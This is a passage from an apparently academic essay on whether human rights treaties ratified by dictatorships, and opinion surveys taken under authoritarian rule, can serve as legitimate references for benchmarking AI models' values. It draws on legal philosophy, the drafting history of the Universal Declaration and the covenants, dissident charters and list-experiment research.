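Rawls's argument also fits the ICCPR poorly, because Article 25 guarantees genuine elections by universal and equal suffrage. If Kazanistan ratified the treaty without a reservation, its government would be promising to replace the political system Rawls defended. It would have to be planning a transition to democracy or not mean its promise. Rawls counted only some of the Universal Declaration as human rights proper, roughly Articles 3 to 18. These include the ban on torture but not Article 19, on free expression, or Article 21, on taking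 part in government. The agreement of decent peoples, as he imagined it, would therefore support a standard for judging torture much better than one for judging the imprisonment of a journalist.

Pettit, in *International Representation by State-independent Bodies*, asks for much less than Rawls. Although he is best known for his work on freedom and democracy, he says that a state authorised by its people "need not be a democracy". He points out that even in the finest democracy people do not choose whether to live under the state. In his view, people authorise a state if they see enough merit in its laws and institutions to have a reason for accepting them besides the fear of punishment. A regime that relies on force alone does not qualify, and Pettit would not call it a state in the proper sense.

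He also argues that a people can have only one spokesman on any set of connected issues. If two bodies could each speak for the Vietnamese on trade, they might commit Vietnam to contradictory policies. The state, democratic or not, must therefore have the final say over who represents its people abroad. Anyone who denies that Vietnam's government can speak for the Vietnamese has to either explain who else can or accept that nobody speaks for them in negotiations that will affect their lives.

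This is a realistic account of many autocracies. A woman in Singapore may value safe streets and good public housing, and willingly go along with her government. On Pettit's account, that government speaks for her abroad. But she has accepted the political order as a whole, and she might accept it just as willingly whether or not Singapore joined the ICCPR. So Pettit can explain why a government is entitled to sign treaties for its people, but this gives no reason to think that they agree with what it signs.

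Pettit's distinction between responsive and indicative representatives is more useful for finding out what people value. Responsive representatives follow instructions or face elections, while indicative ones are similar enough to the people they represent that they would probably decide as those people would. An unelected king who shares his subjects' religion and outlook could in principle be an indicative representative, and his decisions might match theirs quite well. But the only way to know is to compare his views with theirs, and anyone with the evidence to do that can use it to learn what his subjects value without relying on the ratification.

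Buchanan's later argument about undemocratic states, which he called reciprocal legitimation, is more hopeful. As van Rooyen describes it, states and international institutions can make each other more legitimate, so neither has to be fully legitimate at the start. A government that accepts human rights obligations may gain a better claim to rule its citizens, and the institutions that supervise those obligations may gain legitimacy from the support of better governments.

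This avoids having to find a perfectly legitimate state first, and it describes countries in transition fairly well. When elected governments in Chile and Poland agreed in the early 1990s to let individuals bring complaints against them, they gave their citizens another way to hold them to account. But any gain in legitimacy must come from what a government does, and the harshest dictatorships do not reliably improve after ratifying. Even when a treaty does make a government more legitimate, it does so because respecting rights is worth doing. The argument therefore has to assume that the treaty's norms are good, and cannot use the government's consent to prove it.

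### Consent as a reason to be excused

On all these accounts, consent gives a treaty its authority. The international lawyer Besson (2016) rejects this view in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making. Dissolving the Paradox*. She thinks a state's consent gives international law no authority, but a democracy's refusal to consent can excuse it from that authority.

1. *Consent does not make a treaty law.* Treaties bind the states that join them because of a prior rule that agreements must be kept. States cannot have created that rule by agreeing to it, since their agreement would bind them only if the rule already existed.
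2. *Consent does not give law its moral authority.* People can consent to do wrong, and their consent does not make it right.
3. *The authority comes from elsewhere.* Here Besson adapts a theory from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Law has authority over people if following it helps them do what they already have good reason to do. In international affairs this is mostly a matter of coordination. States disagree in good faith about how to act together, and one common rule is better than none.
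4. *People are still entitled to an equal say.* No world parliament exists in which they could have one, so the best available protection is to respect the decisions of states whose people already have an equal say at home.
5. *A democracy may therefore refuse.* If it does not consent to a treaty, the treaty has no moral authority over it. If it does consent, it merely confirms an authority that the treaty had on other grounds.
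6. *An undemocratic government has no such excuse.* Its refusal does not protect anyone's equal say, because its people had none.

China has not ratified the ICCPR, so the treaty does not legally bind it. On this account, though, the Chinese government cannot claim a moral exemption on behalf of its people, because it did not ask them. If the ICCPR has authority for reasons other than ratification, China's refusal to ratify does not weaken that authority.

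In Besson's view, even a democracy cannot opt out of the basic political equality that justifies the exception, or out of absolute rights such as freedom from torture. CEDAW's core is about equality, so the US Senate's refusal to approve the treaty would excuse the United States from little of that core. Consent must also be free, informed and given through a fair procedure.

A case that Besson cites shows how this works for reservations. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago, a democracy, left the ICCPR's complaints protocol and rejoined with a reservation that barred complaints from death row prisoners. The Human Rights Committee found the reservation invalid because it gave one group less protection than everyone else. It then considered a death row prisoner's complaint as if the reservation did not exist. Critics say that such decisions bind a state to something it never accepted. For Besson, this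 objection need not be decisive, because the obligation never came from the state's acceptance. Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol permanently in 2000.

Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, reaches a partly similar view. He gives states only a qualified right to refuse treaties, since some goals, such as preventing widespread human rights abuses, are morally required of everyone. A state may refuse if it has a reasonable objection and proposes a workable alternative. Wanting others to carry the burden is not an acceptable reason, nor is rejecting what nearly all informed scientists believe. But Christiano thinks international law gets its basic legitimacy from states' agreement, which Besson denies.

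An advantage of Besson's theory is that dictators' signatures no longer matter much. A researcher who accepted it would stop counting the parties to a treaty and look at which democracies had refused to join or made reservations, and why. The theory's weak point is its reliance on coordination. Countries need a common rule about which radio frequencies ships use, because the rule is useless unless others follow it too, but a government can stop torturing people whatever its neighbours do. Besson answers that coordination also covers moral questions on which one shared position is better than many. That may be true, but it is a reason to have some shared list of rights, and a much weaker reason to think this list is the right one. If Article 19 deserves its authority, that must be mostly because of what it protects.

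### Binding a government for its people's benefit

When a dictator ratifies a human rights treaty such as the ICCPR, the duties fall mainly on his own officials, and the people he rules benefit. Tinoco's borrowing was different because it created a debt that Costa Ricans would have to repay.

This matters because we need authorisation mostly when we impose burdens on others. I need your permission to sign you up for a loan, but not to promise a third person that I will stop reading your letters. If I break that promise, I cannot excuse myself by saying that you never authorised me to speak for you, because I was committing only myself.

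The Vienna Convention draws a similar distinction for states outside a treaty. The treaty can impose an obligation on such a state only if the state expressly accepts it in writing. If the treaty gives the state a right, the state is presumed to agree unless it indicates otherwise. These rules do not apply to individuals, but the reasoning can be extended to them fairly easily. It supports the conclusion of General Comment 26 that a government cannot take back what it has promised to the people in its territory.

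The lack of an election therefore does not excuse a dictator for breaking the ICCPR. If anything, it strengthens the case for holding him to the treaty, because people who cannot vote him out have few other ways to restrain him. Other governments, courts and dissidents can cite his ratification against him without claiming that he represented his people.

The argument works best for duties that restrain officials, such as the duty not to torture prisoners or jail critics. It works less well when a treaty requires a government to change how private people behave. CEDAW obliges states to act against discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise", and to work on changing social and cultural patterns that treat one sex as inferior. Those duties will eventually affect employers, husbands and religious schools, some of whom will object. Their objections may well be wrong, but a government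 that takes on such duties is committing other people as well as itself, so it matters whether those people authorised it. Where a treaty takes effect only through domestic legislation, an elected parliament can give that authorisation when it passes the law, but Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament.

The treaty that Poland's communist government ratified now limits what the country's elected parliament may do. Even a unanimous referendum would not release Poland from it, because the rule that stops a government from taking away its people's rights applies whether or not the people agree.

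For the same reason, the rule is not evidence of what they think. Under General Comment 26, people have these rights whether they welcome them, reject them or have never heard of them. A villager who approves of beating thieves has the same right not to be beaten as everyone else. Saying that a treaty benefits people is a judgement about what is good for them. That judgement may be excellent, but the drafters made it, not the people themselves.

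A dictatorship's ratification is therefore evidence of its government's legal obligations, but not of its people's beliefs. Vietnam joined the ICCPR in 1982, under the one-party rule that continues today. If a student in Hanoi asks a chatbot whether the government may jail a blogger for criticising it, the chatbot can answer that Vietnam has accepted a treaty that protects free expression, and that the committee monitoring the treaty considers such a jail sentence a violation. To say whether most Vietnamese people would object to the sentence, the chatbot would need evidence from the Vietnamese themselves.

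## Can treaty norms be legitimate without representative consent?

The ban on torture would be a reasonable standard for a model's answers even if no government had ever ratified it. Most people who think so would justify the ban by what torture does to its victims, not by Pinochet's signature. Treaty norms may therefore be a legitimate reference for AI values even if they don't represent anybody. The case for them could rest on what they require, the quality of the institutions that interpret them, how they were drafted, or their later adoption by the people concerned.

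### Authority from getting things right

Raz's theory of authority, which Besson adapted, needs no consent at all. The version in Raz's *The Problem of Authority* has two conditions:

1. A person does better at acting on the reasons she already has if she follows the authority than if she relies on her own judgement.
2. The matter is one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself.

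Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates the first condition with Andy, a patient who knows nothing about medicine. Andy already has reason to take whichever drug will cure him, and he is more likely to take it if he follows a doctor's orders. The doctor therefore has authority over him on that subject, although nobody elected the doctor. A patient who is himself a doctor has no such reason to follow his mother's folk remedies, but even he may do well to obey a colleague who knows slightly less and is not upset about the illness. Under the second condition, an expert's better judgement would not entitle her to give orders about choices such as whom to marry.

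On this theory, an authority's directive replaces the reasons behind it. Andy does not average the prescription with his own hunch.

In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) applies the theory to international law. He argues that law can have some legitimacy even if it is neither democratic nor the result of a free and fair agreement, because it can correct people's biases. Politicians generally know little about people in other countries and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens, so international law doesn't have to be very good to improve on their unaided judgement.

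A researcher writing an answer key may be in a similar position. Her team might be five people with similar educations, working in one office to a deadline. They would probably see without help that a government should not jail a journalist for peaceful criticism. They might be worse at judging when police may break up a march, a subject on which the Human Rights Committee has decades of cases from many countries. If the committee is right more often than they are, they have a reason to use its answers, and they would still have that reason if no party to the ICCPR had ever held an election.

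Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz's theory offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. If my neighbour is a brilliant investor, I may be wise to copy him, but he still has no authority to order me to sell my shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about international institutions. They may know more than any one state because they pool knowledge from many cultures, but this gives them a better claim to say what others should believe than what others must do.

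These objections are serious for anyone who wants to show that states must obey a treaty, but they matter much less when the treaty is used as a benchmark. Hershovitz contrasts a meteorologist, who is an authority on what to believe about the weather, with a police officer directing traffic, who is an authority on what to do. A researcher who wants to know whether it is wrong to jail the journalist needs an authority more like the meteorologist.

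We trust meteorologists because we can compare their forecasts with the weather. A researcher would need a list of the right answers to measure how often a treaty is right about morality, and if she had one, she would not need the treaty. She can check the treaty against cases where she is already confident, such as torture and slavery. These checks give her some evidence of its reliability, but the least evidence about disputed cases, where she most wants help.

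### The law and the morality behind it

In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, Tasioulas (2019) says he thinks people have certain moral rights simply because they are human, and that the purpose of human rights law, including treaties, is to give effect to those rights where law is a suitable way to do so. He compares it with contract law, which on one view exists to uphold certain binding promises. Contract law need not enforce every promise, but it would not serve that purpose if judges used it only to make society richer.

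Tasioulas describes human rights laws and institutions as "fallible human creations" and considers confusing them with the morality they serve a kind of idolatry. He thinks the law has strayed from that morality. In his view, its practitioners tend to treat anything of universal value as a right and are too ready to hand moral problems to legislators and judges.

A researcher building a benchmark can therefore start from the ICCPR and depart from it where she has a strong moral argument. Raz's theory also lets her trust some parts of the law more than others, because an authority can be reliable on one subject but not another. She might follow the absolute ban on torture without hesitation but be more careful with the clause in Article 19 that lets governments restrict speech to protect public morals.

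According to Besson's *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, Buchanan criticises what he calls the Mirroring View, on which legal human rights are justified solely by the moral rights they reflect. If he is right, a legal right may be worth having for other reasons, such as making governments run better health services. This is a sensible defence of a law, but it works less well as a defence of using the law as a benchmark of values, because a rule can be good policy without being the right answer to a moral question. Such a benchmark therefore needs the link to morality even if the law does not.

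### Judging the institution instead of its answers

If a researcher cannot check the answers directly, she can look at who produced them. Buchanan and Keohane, who denied that state consent makes an institution legitimate, also proposed a standard of their own. Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, and its main requirements are these:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
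- *Comparative benefit.* It provides something valuable, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- *Integrity.* What it does is not grossly out of line with the goals and procedures it professes.
- *Openness to revision.* It gives outsiders the information they need to challenge its decisions and even its aims, and it can change in response.

Buchanan and Keohane also keep their presumption that democracies must continue to consent. The first three requirements are matters of degree, and an institution may occasionally be legitimate without meeting all of them. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets them, so they can judge it by its openness instead. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsider to someone buying a used car, who can assume that something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic look at it.

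The Human Rights Committee does fairly well on this test. It questions governments in public and accepts reports from campaign groups, so a Vietnamese blogger who cannot vote out his government can still get evidence to the committee through an organisation abroad. The committee also revises its views. General Comment 34, which supplied the answer key for the jailed journalist case, replaced a much shorter comment from 1983, and the committee invited comments on a draft before adopting it.

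The Human Rights Committee's independence is less certain, because the parties to the ICCPR elect its members and about half of those parties are not democracies. The members serve as individuals, which gives some protection. But judges of the International Court of Justice also serve as individuals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study which found that the side they take in a dispute closely matches how their home states vote in the UN General Assembly. The older UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were states, did far worse. Buchanan and Keohane mention that notorious abusers sat on it and that Libya held the chair in 2003. The same commission had drafted the Universal Declaration and the covenants half a century earlier, so an institution that later goes bad can evidently still produce a good text.

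Applying the standard to human rights treaties also looks circular, since it means judging a human rights institution partly by whether it respects human rights. Buchanan and Keohane can avoid the circularity because they base human rights on interests that everyone has, such as not being attacked, and that existed before any treaty. This seems right, but it is an argument about the content of the norms, so the institutional defence depends on the defence based on content.

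Christiano, as Lefkowitz reports, has a different objection. He argues that an institution that meets the standard will probably produce minimally decent results, and that people may often have reason to go along with them. But this does not oblige people to accept a result they think is mistaken. Lefkowitz replies that this objection demands perfection when a good institution is enough. Our own sense that the institution is mistaken may come from bias, and the institution only has to be more reliable than we are.

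His reply is fair as far as obedience goes. But a benchmark has a further problem, because Buchanan and Keohane deliberately made legitimacy easier to achieve than justice, so that people who disagree about justice could support the same institution. An institution can therefore pass their test even if some of its rules are wrong. Article 6 of the ICCPR, for example, lets countries that have kept the death penalty use it for the most serious crimes. A government that opposes all executions may still have good reason to support the treaty, but Article 6 does not give researchers grounds to mark a model's answer as mistaken for saying that every execution is wrong.

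EJIL: Talk!'s *Comment on Lefkowitz, Philosophy and International Law* warns of a similar danger in legal theory. Lefkowitz uses Buchanan and Keohane's standard to help people identify legitimate law. The reviewer worries that signs of legitimacy could replace the real question of whether following the law helps people act on good reasons. A benchmark researcher would make the same mistake by citing a respected committee instead of explaining why an answer is right.

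### Who wrote the Universal Declaration and the covenants

*Human Rights and the Legitimacy of the International Order* (2008) argues that philosophers cannot justify human rights claims by themselves, and that their theories have to be filled out through public reasoning in legal institutions. If that reasoning draws on many traditions, it can expose the prejudices of any one of them, which would be a reason to trust a text even if its authors represented nobody.

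John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer in the UN Secretariat, wrote the first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947, and René Cassin of France reworked it. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the Commission on Human Rights, whose most influential members included Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng-chun Chang of China. In the autumn of 1948, a General Assembly committee of all member states went through the text line by line in more than 80 meetings.

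Delegates from outside Western Europe and North America changed the text in ways that are still visible:

- *India.* Hansa Mehta objected to the phrase "all men" in Article 1, which became "all human beings".
- *China.* Chang helped to keep God and nature out of Article 1, so that people with different beliefs could accept it. He also wanted a Confucian idea of sympathy for others beside the reference to reason, and the drafters translated it, rather loosely, as "conscience".
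- *Latin America.* Latin American states had 20 of the UN's 58 seats. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pressed for economic and social rights, and Mexico proposed the right to an effective remedy in court, which is now Article 8.
- *The communist states.* Yugoslavia wanted the rights to apply explicitly in colonies, and Article 2 now forbids distinctions based on whether a person's territory is independent. The Soviet Union failed to get an exception to free expression for fascists.

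Some of these improvements came from the delegates of dictatorships. Minerva Bernardino, who fought for the preamble's mention of the equal rights of men and women, represented the Dominican Republic under Rafael Trujillo's brutal dictatorship. She had no mandate from Dominican voters, but that doesn't make the phrase worse. This supports the idea that a varied group of drafters can improve a text without representing anyone.

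However, the group was less varied than its members' nationalities suggest. Malik had a doctorate in philosophy from Harvard and Chang had one from Columbia. The American Anthropological Association had warned the UN in 1947 that the declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America.

Eight states abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948: the Soviet Union, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The communist governments complained, among other things, that the text gave too little weight to the state and did too little against fascism. South Africa's new government was building apartheid and could see how others would use the declaration against it. Saudi Arabia objected to the articles on religion and marriage.

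Only four African countries belonged to the UN, one of which was South Africa. More than 200 million people in Africa and Asia still lived under colonial rule, and the governments that ruled them, including Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, all voted in favour. This is the most serious objection to relying on the drafting. Many viewpoints are supposed to correct one another's biases, but the people best placed to notice a colonial bias were missing.

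The drafting of the covenants partly remedied this. By the time the General Assembly adopted them in 1966, the UN had 122 members, many of them former colonies. Both covenants open with the right of all peoples to self-determination, which is not in the Universal Declaration. Asian, African, Latin American and communist states insisted on it over the colonial powers' objections. Britain and others had also wanted to decide whether the covenants would apply in their colonies, but the General Assembly refused.

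A defender of the treaties can therefore say that governments of formerly colonised peoples helped write the binding texts, even though they had no part in the declaration. That answers the complaint about bias better than the complaint about consent, because many of these governments were not elected either.

### Freedom to change one's religion

The broader membership did not strengthen every right. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration says that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion. Malik had championed the phrase, partly because Lebanon had taken in people fleeing persecution for their beliefs. The Saudi delegate wanted to remove it because traditional Islamic law treats leaving Islam as a crime. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, quoted the Qur'an to defend the phrase.

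The 1948 Universal Declaration kept the explicit freedom to change one's religion, but the ICCPR did not. The draft covenant included a freedom "to maintain or to change" one's religion. In the 1960 debate, Saudi Arabia again objected. Brazil and the Philippines suggested "to have", Britain asked to add "or to adopt", and the final text protects the freedom to have or to adopt a religion of one's choice. Governments could read this wording as including or omitting a right to leave a religion, depending on which they wanted.

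In General Comment 22 (1993), the Human Rights Committee interpreted "to have or to adopt" as including the right to replace one religion with another or to become an atheist.

Suppose a test item describes a state that imprisons a man for converting from Islam to Christianity. This plainly violates the Universal Declaration, which includes the freedom to change religion. It probably violates the ICCPR too, since that treaty forbids coercion that would impair a person's choice of religion, but the governments that negotiated it left out the explicit freedom to change religion. A researcher who wants a firm answer has to rely on the Human Rights Committee, whose experts later interpreted the treaty to include that freedom.

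Neither delegate's speech is good evidence of what his country's population believed about conversion, so the dispute also does not show a disagreement between peoples. The Saudi delegate served a king who had not asked Saudis what they thought. Khan belonged to the Ahmadi minority, and in 1974 Pakistan's elected parliament amended the constitution to declare that Ahmadis were not Muslims.

The episode weakens the argument from drafting but does not defeat it. Requiring many governments to agree can remove one country's prejudices from a treaty, but it can also remove a right that some governments find inconvenient. A researcher cannot tell which has happened from the agreement alone, so she has to look at what the governments took out and decide whether it should have stayed.

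### Charter 77 and Charter 08

People can also take up a treaty's norms after their government has ratified it. Czechoslovakia abstained on the Universal Declaration in 1948, but its communist government ratified the ICCPR in 1975 and published the text in the official collection of laws the next year. In January 1977 some 240 people, among them the playwright Václav Havel and the philosopher Jan Patočka, issued Charter 77. They welcomed the covenant's publication and listed the rights that existed in their country only on paper, beginning with freedom of expression.

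The police took the signatories in for questioning, and many lost their jobs. Patočka died in March after long interrogations. The government also assembled actors and singers at the National Theatre in Prague to sign a declaration of loyalty, and newspapers printed thousands of names. Many who signed the declaration had never seen the charter it denounced.

Chinese dissidents modelled Charter 08 on Charter 77 and released it in December 2008, for the sixtieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration. It called for free expression, elections and independent courts, and for an end to the crime of "inciting subversion of state power". About 300 people signed it at first, and more than 10,000 signed later. A court convicted Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, of that crime and sentenced him to eleven years in prison. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017.

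China has not ratified the ICCPR, so the signatories of Charter 08 endorsed norms that did not bind their government. People can evidently accept a treaty's norms without ratification prompting them to.

These signatures are much better evidence of sincere belief than a government's ratification, because signing was dangerous and brought no obvious reward. They are also strong evidence against the claim that free expression is a foreign idea with no support in Czech or Chinese society. But very few people signed. Fewer than 2,000 people signed Charter 77 before communist rule ended, roughly one in 8,000 of the population, and about one in 130,000 signed Charter 08.

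Such numbers depend on fear as much as on opinion. Suppose a country has ten million adults, eight million of them agree with a charter, and one in 8,000 of those who agree dares to sign it. The charter gets 1,000 signatures. It would also get 1,000 if only two million agreed but one in 2,000 of them dared to sign. Someone who sees only the list of names therefore cannot tell whether most adults agree with the charter.

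Courage also doesn't show that a view is common or correct. Egypt hanged the Islamist writer Sayyid Qutb in 1966. He held his beliefs as firmly as Havel or Liu, and he thought man-made laws usurped God's authority. If willingness to suffer for a norm made it a fair standard for everyone, Qutb's norms would qualify too. Someone who counts Charter 08 but not Qutb is relying on a judgement about which of them was right.

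Later events sometimes show that a minority had wide support. In June 1990 Civic Forum, which Havel and other signatories had helped found, won about half the vote in the Czech part of the country. But that result is only loosely connected to the ICCPR, because people were mainly voting to end communist rule. China has had no comparable election.

### Treaties that new democracies kept

When a new democracy stays in the ICCPR after a dictator joined it, this shows little about whether its people approve of the covenant, because no state can leave it. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, both new states confirmed that they were parties, but under the Human Rights Committee's doctrine their people would have kept the covenant's protection even without this confirmation.

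The Convention against Torture is a slightly better test, because the elected governments that followed Pinochet could have withdrawn Chile from it. They didn't, but states, democratic or not, almost never leave the convention, so Chile's continued membership is weak evidence about Chilean opinion.

Chilean voters did have a more direct say in July 1989, after Pinochet had lost his plebiscite but before he left office. About nine in ten valid votes approved a constitutional amendment that obliges the state to respect the rights in the treaties Chile has ratified. But the vote covered 54 changes as a single package, so people who wanted most of the others had to accept this one too.

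South Africa offers the best evidence of this kind. Its apartheid government abstained from the 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never joined the ICCPR. After the country's first election open to all races, in 1994, an elected assembly wrote a new constitution and asked the public for suggestions. It received about two million, most of them signatures on petitions. The constitution's bill of rights covers much of the same ground as the ICCPR and requires courts to consider international law when interpreting those rights. South Africa ratified the covenant only in 1998, two years after the constitution was complete.

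South Africans had a real say in the norms in their bill of rights before their government ratified the treaty. A researcher could reasonably claim that those norms have representative legitimacy in South Africa, citing the election and the constitution. That evidence would be equally good if the government had never ratified the treaty, but it applies only to South Africans.

### What does ratification add?

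Each of these arguments seems to work without ratification. If Article 19 is a good standard because jailing critics is wrong, it would be just as good with ten parties as with 175. If it is a good standard in South Africa because an elected assembly adopted something like it, then the constitution justifies it. An argument that needs ratification, such as the claim that governments speak for their people, fails wherever the government has no right to speak for them.

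Some treaties are widely ratified, yet few people would use them as a standard for a model's values. More than 180 states are party to the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, more than have joined the ICCPR. The drugs convention obliges them to limit cannabis to medical and scientific purposes. If the number of parties made a treaty a good reference for values, a researcher would have to mark a model down for approving of Canada's decision to legalise cannabis, and it is hard to imagine her doing so. She chooses the ICCPR over the drugs convention because she finds its content more convincing or thinks it more relevant to values, and both are her own judgements.

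The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to give the number of states a role that does not depend on consent. Under his principle of salience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, if many states with a large combined population have agreed on a code of practice, other states have some duty to follow it too, but only if wider adoption would make those states and the international order more legitimate. A long list of parties matters because it picks out one workable set of rules from many. But someone still has to judge whether spreading the rules would be an improvement, and that judgement would separate the ICCPR from the drugs convention.

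Ratification may still help produce good norms. In *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law*, Lefkowitz (2023) argues that state consent is valuable mainly as a way of making international law, to the extent that the law is good. Governments that will be bound by a text will read it carefully and object to provisions that favour their rivals. They will also object to other provisions, as the religion clause shows.

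Ratification also had practical effects that a purely moral argument would have lacked. Without enough ratifications, the ICCPR would not have taken effect, and there would be no Human Rights Committee to interpret it. Charter 77 could quote the government's own law, which was safer for its signatories and more embarrassing for the government than quoting a philosopher. These are good reasons to want states to ratify, but they do not make a ratified norm more likely to be correct or show that more people accept it.

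Using an existing treaty has the further advantage of limiting a benchmark designer's discretion. If she commits to the whole ICCPR in advance, she cannot quietly drop the articles on which her favourite model does badly. Any detailed text that she did not write could provide much of this benefit, although a treaty with a public record of interpretation is unusually suitable. She would still choose the treaty, the articles to test and the interpretation to apply.

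She could avoid the moral judgement by claiming only that the score measures how well a model applies the ICCPR. That is a legal skill, and the treaty is by definition the right answer key for it. If she calls the score a measure of the model's values, or calls a low-scoring answer misaligned, she is claiming that the treaty's answers are morally right. Gabriel's worry about imposing one moral theory on people who reject it then applies to her, however many states have ratified the treaty.

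The choice still isn't arbitrary, because she can give reasons for it. She can defend the answer on the jailed journalist by arguing that people need to learn what their government is doing, and that officials who can imprison their critics can more easily hide corruption and mistakes. She can add that the Human Rights Committee reached the same conclusion after hearing from many countries, and that people in Prague and Beijing risked prison for it. A reader in Hanoi who disagrees can then say which part of the argument is wrong.

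## Do opinion surveys represent people under authoritarian rule better?

A researcher could ask people in Hanoi whether they object to jailing a blogger, but ratification involves no such question to the public. A survey gives a street vendor's answer the same weight as a minister's, and it records disagreement. A list of treaty parties has a single entry for Turkey, while Pew's 2015 survey found the public there divided over whether to allow criticism of the government.

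But surveys can represent people's opinions only if interviewers are free to ask questions and people feel free to answer them, and neither is certain in a country that imprisons critics.

### How survey answers become a value reference

The usual method comes from Anthropic, where Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project that interviews people in many countries about their beliefs. The scoring has four steps:

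1. For each question, the share of a country's respondents who chose each option becomes that country's reference.
2. The model gets the same question, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each option.
3. They compare the two sets of percentages. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, identical answers score 1 and answers with no overlap score 0.
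4. They average the similarity over all the questions.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If we count everyone else as choosing democracy, the model's similarity score on this question is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. Over the whole dataset, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

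Durmus and colleagues studied whose opinions a model's answers resemble, without claiming how closely a model should match anyone. Some later work treats survey answers more as a target. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) calls the WVS answers a "ground-truth", and *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) proposes using them to train models.

The closest recent successor to GlobalOpinionQA is *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which tests whether telling a model which country to consider moves its answers closer to that country's. It puts 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and compares their answers with those from thirteen countries, including Egypt, Russia and China. A model does well by matching what people in these countries told interviewers, even if fear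 affected their answers.

Even honest answers can be hard to compare. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which scores models against a European survey, points to a long debate about whether the same question measures the same thing in different cultures. The WVS, for example, asks how essential it is to democracy that "people obey their rulers". People who disagree about this may all say that democracy matters a great deal to them, but mean different things by it.

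### Asking without making anyone confess

Survey researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their opinions. Suppose 40% of people in a country tell an interviewer that newspapers should be free to criticise the president. The researchers suspect that others agree but are afraid to say so.

1. They divide 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000.
2. People in one group see three harmless statements, such as "I would rather live in a city than a village". Each person reports how many of the statements they agree with, but never which ones. The average is 1.5.
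3. People in the other group see the same three statements plus the one about newspapers. Their average is 2.1.
4. Since chance decided who joined which group, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. The extra 0.6 must come from the statement about newspapers, so about 60% of people agree with it.
5. Only 40% agreed when asked directly, so the estimate of self-censorship is 20 percentage points.

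Someone who answers "two" has not revealed their opinion about newspapers. But someone who agrees with all four statements has to answer "four", which gives the opinion away, so a cautious person may answer "three" instead. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

The method is also imprecise. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about one, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly nine points, whereas asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about two. People tend to miss items on longer lists, which lowers the estimate and can be mistaken for the effect of fear.

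### What list experiments found in Russia and China

In Russia, the gap was small at first. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran list experiments in early 2015. In one version, people saw the names of three other politicians, with or without Vladimir Putin's, and reported how many they supported. The lists put Putin's support at about 80%. When interviewers asked directly, 86% supported him in January and 88% in March, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*

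The same researchers repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, and this time the lists suggested that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls showed. But *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, by Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, also reports placebo tests, which add an item that people have no reason to lie about. Those estimates were also too low, so at least part of the gap probably came from the method. Russians may have become more afraid, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

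Estimates for China vary more. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* used four list experiments in an online survey and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 points. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several teams' results. An early experiment inside the WVS found a gap of only four points. Later, more careful experiments put trust in or support for the national leadership at 62% to 77%.

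The largest gap comes from two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people. In the first, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, compared with 65 to 70% when the lists were used. The share who avoided protest because they feared repression was 8% when asked directly and nearly 40% with the lists. Even the lists may overstate support, because people who think the state monitors the internet have reason to be careful with any online form.

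So most Chinese people seem to support their government, though far fewer than the 90% or more that direct surveys report. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* found majority trust in the central government but no evidence of majority support for abolishing the presidential term limit when China abolished it in 2018. The National People's Congress had approved the change by 2,958 votes to 2. Its votes are therefore a worse guide to what Chinese people think than even an imperfect survey, and one of its committees decides whether China ratifies treaties.

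Almost all of these experiments are about leaders and governments, so their results may not carry over to questions about rights. *Autocratic Trust Bias* compares answers from more than 140,000 people in 36 African countries, some of whom believed that the government had commissioned the survey. In more autocratic countries, that belief noticeably changed answers about the relationship between citizens and the state. People probably have less reason to lie about whether a man may beat his wife than about whether they trust the police, so surveys are likely to be more reliable on some rights than on others.

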